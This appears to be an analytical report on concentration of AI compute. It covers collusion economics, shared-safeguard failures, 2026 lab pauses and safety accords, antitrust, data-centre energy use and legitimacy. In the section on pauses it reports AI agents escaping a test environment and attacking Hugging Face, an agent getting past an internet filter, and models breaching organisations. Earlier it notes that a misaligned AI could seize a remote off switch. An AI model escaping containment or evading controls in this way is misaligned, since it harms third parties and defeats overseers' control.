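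The formula also treats a reckless step as equally damaging whoever takes it. That is reasonable for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since a single release is enough, but some harms grow with the compute behind them. If ten actors each hold a tenth of the compute, and damage is proportional to the holder's share, the expected damage is 10 × 5% × 1/10 = 5% of the maximum. For three equal holders it is 3 × 5% × 1/3, which is also 5%, because accidents are fewer but larger.

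Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If multiparty control lets any of ten parties block a training run, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block 40% of the runs that should go ahead. Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger and note that a veto gives each holder great power.

### Keeping an agreement

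Companies can break an agreement to be careful. Economists have studied a similar problem in price-fixing, where every firm profits from a high price but each could briefly profit more by undercutting the others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report on mergers for the European Commission's competition department, presents the standard model.

In the model, n identical firms sell the same product over and over again. If they all keep the price high, they share a total profit of π each period, and each gets π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Firms care less about later profits than about present ones, and the discount factor δ measures by how much: €1 in the next period is worth €δ now. Keeping the agreement is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ²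 + …) = π/[n(1 − δ)], while cheating is worth π. Cooperation therefore holds only if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to capture.

For AI safety, charging the high price corresponds to taking costly precautions, and undercutting corresponds to skipping them to win customers. In the price model, firms punish cheating with a price war, which benefits customers, but if AI developers punish a careless rival by becoming careless themselves, the public suffers. The condition applies equally to agreements on safety and agreements to overcharge, so an industry that finds one easy will probably find the other easy too.

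Real companies differ in size, and unequal market shares make this kind of cooperation harder. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the smaller of two firms, with market share s, will cooperate only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. SpaceXAI has about 10% of the compute held by the five leading American developers. If compute is a fair guide to profits, which is doubtful, it would need a discount factor of 0.9, the same as a member of a group of ten equal firms. In the race model, by contrast, a dominant leader improves safety.

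In the model, everybody also notices cheating at once. If the others take k periods to find out, the cheater collects π in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five firms that take two periods to catch a cheater need a discount factor of at least 0.89 instead of 0.8. Unlike most prices, a skipped safety test is not easy to see, even for the developer's cloud provider.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, while in Ivaldi and colleagues' model, transparency helps firms cooperate. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A developer is tempted to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but news that a rival has skipped a test gives the others a chance to respond. Developers could therefore publish their precautions and report their capabilities only to a regulator,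 provided that the regulator can keep those reports confidential.

Cooperation also requires developers to expect their rivalry to last. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that cooperation is harder in innovative markets, and AI may be an extreme case if the winner expects to end the competition for good. Suppose developers have a yearly discount factor of 0.95 but see a 20% chance each year that the rivalry will end. Their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Four equal firms could just sustain an agreement, since they need 0.75, but five could not. Dal Bó (2007) finds in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* that cooperation also weakens when the discount factor is volatile, even if its average stays the same.

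High barriers to entry, such as the cost of compute, favour cooperation because newcomers would otherwise erode the profits that existing firms are trying to protect. But these barriers only make cooperation possible. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economic theory cannot predict whether firms in a particular industry will cooperate, and empirical studies disagree about whether cartels are more common where there are fewer firms.

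### When everyone shares the same fault

Fewer holders usually means more shared equipment, so a single fault can disable several supposedly separate parts at once, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. If three developers rent from one cloud company, a hole in its access controls could expose all three developers' models. If every developer relies on the same outside test, a blind spot in the test lets the same flaw through in every model.

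Some of the tools for governing compute would add to the problem. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or a misaligned AI system could take over a remote off switch to disable computing infrastructure. They also expect a regulator's records of everyone's training runs to be a uniquely attractive target for spies.

Suppose three companies each have their own safeguard, and each safeguard has an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 14%, and the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. If the companies instead share one safeguard with the same 5% chance of failing, the chance of any failure falls by about two-thirds, to 5%. But any failure would then affect all three companies, so they are 400 times as likely to fail together.

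Whether shared or separate safeguards are better depends on the danger. If one escaped model could cause a catastrophe, a shared safeguard is better because the priority is to prevent any failure. Separate safeguards are better if the world could recover from an attack as long as some developers and data centres were still working.

Separate companies under a common rule could get some of both advantages. If the rule required each of three companies to build its own safeguard to a higher standard, and this cut each safeguard's failure rate from 5% to 2%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 6%, close to the figure for a shared system. The chance of all three failing would be one in 125,000. However, a mistake in the rule itself would still affect all three companies.

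## Have the few leading AI companies coordinated on safety?

In 2026 the leading AI companies had good reasons to coordinate. Only five American developers had very large amounts of compute, several of their models had escaped from tests, and most of their chief executives said publicly that progress was too fast. By early December the companies had held talks, made promises and signed several joint documents. But they had made no enforceable agreement, and none seems to have paused because a competitor did.

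News reports often run together four kinds of conduct. In a unilateral pause, a company stops some of its work on its own. A matching promise commits one company to something a rival has already promised. In a joint undertaking, at least two leading developers back the same text or set up a body together. An enforceable agreement gives somebody the power to penalise a company that breaks it. Company statements and press reports from February to 4 December 2026 yield these counts:

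| Conduct | Cases found | Did a competitor change its conduct as a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pauses | 6 | No known case |
| Matching promises | 1 | Yes, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did |
| Joint undertakings | 5 | Too early to tell: one is still a plan, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December |
| Enforceable agreements | 0 | – |

Of the six pauses, three were by OpenAI, two by Anthropic and one by Meta. OpenAI's several stoppages in July and August count as one because they followed the same incident.

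### A pledge that depended on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

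The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If they stay roughly level, Anthropic may never have the lead it wants before pausing.

More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

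OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. In its endorsement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to "work led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs", but it did not promise to slow down.

### Pauses that rivals did not copy

OpenAI first paused training after an accident. In July about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for models it was preparing to deploy. It held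 back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. At the end of the month OpenAI also shelved its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In a 30 November post quoted by the conservative blog Hot Air in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage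 of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

Most of these pauses followed problems with the company's own models, and none led a rival to announce a pause. Google unveiled its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google restricted access at first, but it did not wait for OpenAI. The count would not include any delay that a company made quietly to match a rival.

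### The one promise a rival matched

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

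The others who replied committed to less. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (still often called xAI), wrote "Dario is right" and proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the call. But he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so his support did not commit the company. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

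Amodei's theory is that recruiting leads rivals to copy good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

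The theory probably works best for practices that cost little. Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute. A rival can hire similar evaluators without falling behind, but it could lose customers and researchers if it matched a long pause.

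### Five joint undertakings

The White House accord of 29 September is the only joint undertaking that all five leading developers have signed. Nvidia also signed it. None of its promises would require anyone to slow down.

On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by that date.

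The accord has no penalties, but it may gain some legal weight. The same day, the Department of Justice cited it in a memo on how companies should control their use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company that ignored its promises might find it harder to persuade prosecutors that it had been careful. The department also said it would not act as a general regulator of AI.

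The most ambitious effort, still at the planning stage, is a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to model on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

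According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and support outside testing before release. It would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared the standards would become a barrier to competitors.

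In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has said how the promises will be enforced.

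The other two undertakings are narrower or vaguer. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* on 2 December, eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a US government call to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The government had already published the technical standards, and no signatory had to give up a product. Two days later, executives from several AI companies joined King Charles III to launch the Dumfries House Principles. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National says the guidelines are not designed to shape future regulation.

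### Sharing information and restricting output

A real agreement to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could look like rivals agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers would wait longer for better models than if the companies competed freely.

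A safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. OpenAI could therefore probably tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped and how to close the gap. If the two companies agreed not to start any large training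 run before June, they would be restricting output, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether that is legal.

If AI companies run the same safety test and each decides for itself what to do with the result, the test mostly provides information. If they agree that nobody may release a model that fails, they also decide which products reach the market. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model meets it.

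### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, had said that his company needed no waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety. He could be right about the talks even if the companies would need a waiver to agree to slow down.

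Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He is concerned that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

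Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said that existing law could allow coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Neither remark settles whether rivals may agree to limit how fast they develop AI. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking a panel of experts that question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

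Companies could get more certainty without an exemption. The Justice Department already offers business reviews, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026. One submission to the agencies proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would probably exceed that threshold in any market for frontier models.

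Guidance from the agencies would not stop private lawsuits, but Congress could limit them by statute. Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that an agreement to slow development reduces the value of their subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it among themselves. To win, they would have to prove that an agreement exists. Executives have publicly endorsed a slowdown, but their statements do not show an agreed limit.

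Competition law may therefore have discouraged a pact on speed, but it did not prevent the companies from planning a standards body. It also does not explain why nobody matched OpenAI's pauses, because a company may lawfully slow down after seeing a rival do so, provided the two have not agreed on it.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC's investigation of AI companies, which it confirmed on 30 September, concerns consumer protection. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes it from a 2024 inquiry into how partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers affect competition. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies.

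Nothing published about the FTC's investigation suggests that the agency is examining a joint slowdown, so the investigation is not evidence that competition law blocked one. The investigation could still affect coordination. If the FTC punishes companies for unsafe conduct, each will have a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. But companies may become less willing to share frank incident reports that could be used against them.

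### Washington and Beijing

Alberto blames governments for the lack of coordination, saying they don't share the industry's fear. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled, according to 李. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

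Amodei also thinks voluntary coordination is not enough. He wrote in September that the most effective way to slow development is to regulate all American frontier companies, because that covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In his second essay, in November, he proposed principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

But the companies were partly responsible for the government's inaction. The White House plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed it. So Meta could both decline to join a voluntary slowdown and help prevent a compulsory one. Huang's opposition suggests that counting only developers understates how many companies can obstruct an agreement.

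Rivalry with China makes a slowdown harder for American companies, whether there are few or many of them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also widen its lead, partly through chip controls. Chinese state media portrayed his proposal as an attempt to hold China back, and *China Daily* compared it to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

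An agreement with China would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The article argues that AI training poses a similar problem, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud provider could probably tell the two apart. However, the provider could not easily measure how fast a model is improving itself.

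These explanations fit the events after September better than the events of February, when Anthropic weakened its pledge because of competitors. The same few companies led the field both times, so their number cannot explain why they became more willing to cooperate. The summer's incidents probably mattered more. There is also no larger industry that faced the same incidents to compare them with, and such an industry might have coordinated even less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went furthest, perhaps because three companies can agree more easily than five, or because their leaders already agreed about the danger.

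## Does concentration make better use of chips and electricity?

The coordination claim covers resources as well as safety. If a few companies run most of the world's AI chips, they might use less electricity for cooling, leave fewer chips idle and repeat less of each other's training. They might also direct more compute to socially valuable work. Large sites do use less energy for cooling, but for AI the saving is small. More is wasted through idle chips than through cooling, and large owners have many idle chips.

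### Energy overhead

A data centre needs electricity to run its computers and for overhead such as cooling and power distribution. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with no overhead would score 1.0, and one that uses half a unit of energy on overhead for every unit used for computing scores 1.5.

*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average PUE of 1.52, little changed in seven years. More than a quarter of its respondents work in data centres over 15 years old. The average falls to 1.36 when sites are weighted by size, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres in 2025. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence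 Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates 1.145 for American sites that serve AI equipment.

Suppose the computers at each site draw a steady 100 megawatts:

| Type of site | PUE | Total power | Overhead per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google average, 2025 | 1.09 | 109 MW | 79 GWh |
| US average for AI, 2024 | 1.145 | 114.5 MW | 127 GWh |
| Survey average by capacity, 2026 | 1.36 | 136 MW | 315 GWh |
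| Survey average per site, 2026 | 1.52 | 152 MW | 456 GWh |

Google's site uses 28% less electricity than the average site in the survey, but only 5% less than the average American AI site. The second comparison is fairer because few companies would put a new AI cluster in a 15-year-old building designed for office servers.

Even that 5% may not depend on market share. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon Web Services funded, compares the twenty largest operators and finds that those with purpose-built sites and control over the building, servers and workloads tend to use less energy and water for cooling. A landlord with many tenants has to cool whatever equipment the tenants install. A company with one well-designed site could get much of the same benefit.

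PUE also ignores water use, and operators can often lower their PUE by evaporating more water for cooling. It counts the electricity that idle servers draw as computing energy, so a site full of idle chips can still have an excellent PUE.

### Idle chips

Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. If a server is busy for a fraction u of the time, and draws its maximum when busy, its electricity per unit of work is:

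1 + 0.2 × (1 − u)/u

Electricity per unit of work comes to 1.8 at 20% utilisation and 1.05 at 80%. Raising utilisation from 20% to 80% would therefore save 42% of the electricity per unit of work, far more than moving to a site with better cooling would save. The same work would also need only a quarter of the chips.

Smith and colleagues assume these levels, 80% for training servers and 20% by 2030 for inference servers. The inference figure is lower because a chatbot needs enough chips for its busiest hour. They based both figures on conversations with industry experts and say there is hardly any measured data. The Information reports, by contrast, that training is harder to keep efficient than inference because researchers stop between bursts of work to study the results.

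The Information also reports that SpaceXAI was getting only about 11% of the theoretical computing power of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival said most competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. At 40%, SpaceXAI could have done the same work with about 137,500 chips. This measure counts only arithmetic, so a chip that is busy moving data scores badly. But the comparison shows that a developer can own one of the largest collections of chips and use it less efficiently than its rivals do.

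Renting from a large cloud company doesn't solve the problem either. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, found average utilisation of 5% across tens of thousands of clusters on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. Cast AI has an interest in finding waste, but independent research also finds low utilisation. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half of all jobs on a research cluster used, on average, less than 5% of the chips' computing units. Clusters like this often reserve whole chips for one job at a time, so other jobs can't use the spare capacity. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes how idle chips in the Chinese company Alibaba's clusters are scattered across machines, lack matching processors or are held in users' reservations.

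A larger fleet can still help when its users are busy at different times. Suppose four companies each need 100,000 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and each keeps two standard deviations in reserve. Separately, they need 4 × 200,000 = 800,000 chips. If their demand varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is √4 × 50,000 = 100,000, so a shared fleet needs only 400,000 + 200,000 = 600,000. If they are all busiest at the same hours, the shared fleet still needs 800,000.

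Companies can share capacity without merging. Tom's Hardware suggests that SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic partly because it had more capacity than users of its own model, Grok, needed. A single cloud company can also fill quiet periods with non-urgent work. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that sends non-urgent requests to chips that are handling few urgent ones, which reduces the chip-hours needed while still meeting response-time guarantees.

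### Shifting load to help the grid

Electricity grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If data centres used less power in those hours, the same grid could serve more of them. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, examined regions that account for 95% of US demand. Facilities Dive reports that these regions could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if it could be cut by the equivalent of a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year (0.25% of its maximum running time), and 126 gigawatts if it could be cut by the equivalent of about 88 hours (1%).

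The cost to a data centre would be modest. If the owner of a one-gigawatt site spreads its $38 billion cost over five years, leaving the site idle for 88 hours a year wastes about $76 million, or 1% of the annual cost.

Latitude Media calls the 2025 study limited in scope and notes a concern that flexibility could increase total emissions. A follow-up, the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), found that even modest cuts in electricity use at peak hours could substantially reduce the number of new power plants needed over the next decade.

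Large companies have some advantage here because those with sites in several regions can move work away from a strained grid. But a small owner can also pause a training run, and a grid operator can require flexibility from everyone it connects. Training is the easiest work to pause, and Smith and colleagues expect its share of AI servers' power to fall from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. After that, flexibility will depend more on how much inference can be delayed.

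### Duplicated training

Final training runs use only a small part of AI developers' compute, so five developers that each train a similar model may duplicate less work than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

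Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if final training runs were still 10% of research compute, they used 5% of the total. If all five leading developers had the same amount of compute and divided it this way, replacing their five final runs with one of the same size would save four-fifths of that 5%, or 4% of their compute. That is about 2% of the world's compute. The developers might well use the saved compute for a larger run.

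Avoiding duplicate experiments could save more, since experiments would take up about 45% of compute on the same assumptions. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) can copy some of what larger companies discover, but Epoch AI finds that they spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments probably repeat work that rivals have done in secret. Nobody can check how many experiments are redundant while the results stay secret, but if a fifth of them were, avoiding them would save another 9% of the five developers' compute.

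Many experiments that look alike produce different knowledge. If two teams try different ways to make a model reason, they may find that only one works, and a single team might have tried only the other. Repeating an experiment can also expose a mistake in the original. Developers could avoid much of the true duplication by publishing more results, without merging. Merged companies would still have to answer users' questions, which takes about as much compute as research does.

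### Socially valuable work

There is no agreed measure of how much compute goes to socially valuable work, and utilisation is a poor substitute. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that academic clusters handle more short jobs, debugging and interactive sessions than many commercial ones. A scientist who reserves a chip all afternoon to fix a program may barely use it and still do more good than an advertising system that keeps its chips busy all day.

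Companies mostly give compute to the uses they expect to be profitable, and they would do so whether five companies owned the compute or five hundred. Concentration mainly changes how many companies a government or a university researcher has to persuade to allocate it differently.

### Lower overhead, higher total use

Data centres are using more electricity even as they become more efficient. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They project 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, with a full range of 521 to 843. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency projected only about 430 terawatt-hours for 2030. The two projections differ mostly because they rely on different forecasts of chip shipments.

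Over the same period, Smith and colleagues expect the average American PUE to improve from 1.45 to 1.36. Overhead per unit of computing would fall by a fifth, but total overhead would rise from about 60 to 172 terawatt-hours because there would be much more computing.

Cheaper computing can raise demand. If a new design cuts the electricity per unit of work by 20%, total electricity use still rises if customers want over 25% more work. It is hard to know how much of the recent growth comes from cheaper computing, since better models and huge investment also attract users. Trellis reports that Google's electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025, even though its data centres were among the most efficient. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) adds that the company's water use and emissions reached record levels.

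Large sites also concentrate the burden on local resources such as water. For illustration, at one litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, a 100-megawatt site would use 876 million litres a year. Ten smaller sites might use more in total, but no single town would have to supply it all.

### The Texas pause

In July 2026, New York halted new data centre projects for a year. On 3 August, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to stop connecting data centres until they had audited the applicants. A photograph with Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026), apparently taken the week before, shows a protest against data centres at the state Capitol.

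Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects in Texas had requested grid connections totalling 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand was 91 gigawatts. Most of these projects will probably never be built. Data centres accounted for about 427 gigawatts of the requests, nearly three times the grid capacity that Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to need in 2030.

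Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that applicants must disclose their owners, financing, power and water use, and measures to protect neighbours. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the regulator had already asked 377 data centre companies about water and power, and only 28 replied. Under Abbott's order, projects that fail to comply with the audit cannot connect.

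The pause was narrower than the first reports suggested. By 27 August, KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays and that many other projects were not covered. Sites outside ERCOT's territory and those that generate all their own power are exempt. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that developers can avoid the pause by installing gas generators, often near rural communities. This would avoid straining the grid, but residents would have a power plant nearby as well as a data centre. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warned lenders that nobody knew how long the audits would take.

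### Burden and exclusion

Some opponents object to the burden of a data centre and others to having no say over it. One way to tell these complaints apart is by what would resolve them. A family worried about its electricity bill might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power lines, as Abbott had demanded earlier in the summer. Better cooling could resolve a complaint about water use in Corpus Christi, which has suffered severe droughts. These complaints, like those about noise or the more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks that Texas gives data centre developers, can be addressed by reducing the burden, compensating the people who bear it, or building elsewhere.

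Other complaints would remain even if the site used no water. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, reports that companies often consult communities, but the communities rarely feel heard. It also says that technology companies successfully lobbied for European Union rules that keep individual data centres' energy and water figures from residents and journalists. These complaints concern procedural legitimacy, and compensation alone would not resolve them.

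The Texas audit deals mainly with burdens. It gives officials information and a reason to refuse a connection, but does not give residents a vote. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted laws instead.

IHRB suggests community benefit agreements, in which a company makes enforceable promises about matters such as local jobs and environmental protection. These can address both kinds of complaint, because residents negotiate the terms. But the agreements depend on bargaining power, and a hyperscaler that can build in many other places has more than a county that needs the tax revenue.

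## When is control over compute legitimate?

Residents who want a say over a data centre, and not just lower bills, are questioning the company's right to decide. In April 2026 the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) linked their complaint to a wider one and called the two a "double legitimacy crisis". It described a procedural crisis, in which people have little influence over AI decisions that affect them, and a structural crisis, in which a few companies, and a few people inside them, control powerful AI systems with little oversight. IHRB attributes both to the same failure of governance.

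The two problems may need different remedies, though. A county could win a veto over every data centre within its borders and still have no influence over the models that companies train elsewhere. A parliament with firm control of frontier AI could still put a data centre next to a town that doesn't want one. Whether either problem amounts to a crisis also depends on which kind of legitimacy is lacking.

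### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is a widespread belief in that right. An institution can have either kind without the other. For example, a popular government may oppress a minority, and most people may despise a fair and lawful regulator. Opinion polls measure only belief, but belief affects behavior, because people are more likely to evade rules they think nobody had the right to make. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* compares legitimacy to a shared stock that institutions deplete when they issue judgments no human has verified. The paper predicts that a shortage of legitimacy will outlast any shortage of compute.

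### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, identified two sources of legitimacy. *Input* legitimacy comes from participation, usually through elections. *Output* legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt later added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from the process in between, when an institution gives reasons, listens to the people concerned and answers for its mistakes.

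Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. For example, many voters accept an unelected central bank if it keeps inflation low. Good procedure rarely makes up for bad results or the lack of a vote, but secrecy or corruption can discredit even an elected institution that gets good results.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar tests to AI. He argues that power must be used for justified ends, through proper procedures, and by someone with the authority to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal object that people who discuss AI governance often ask only how to get good outcomes and overlook procedure.

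### Two stricter standards

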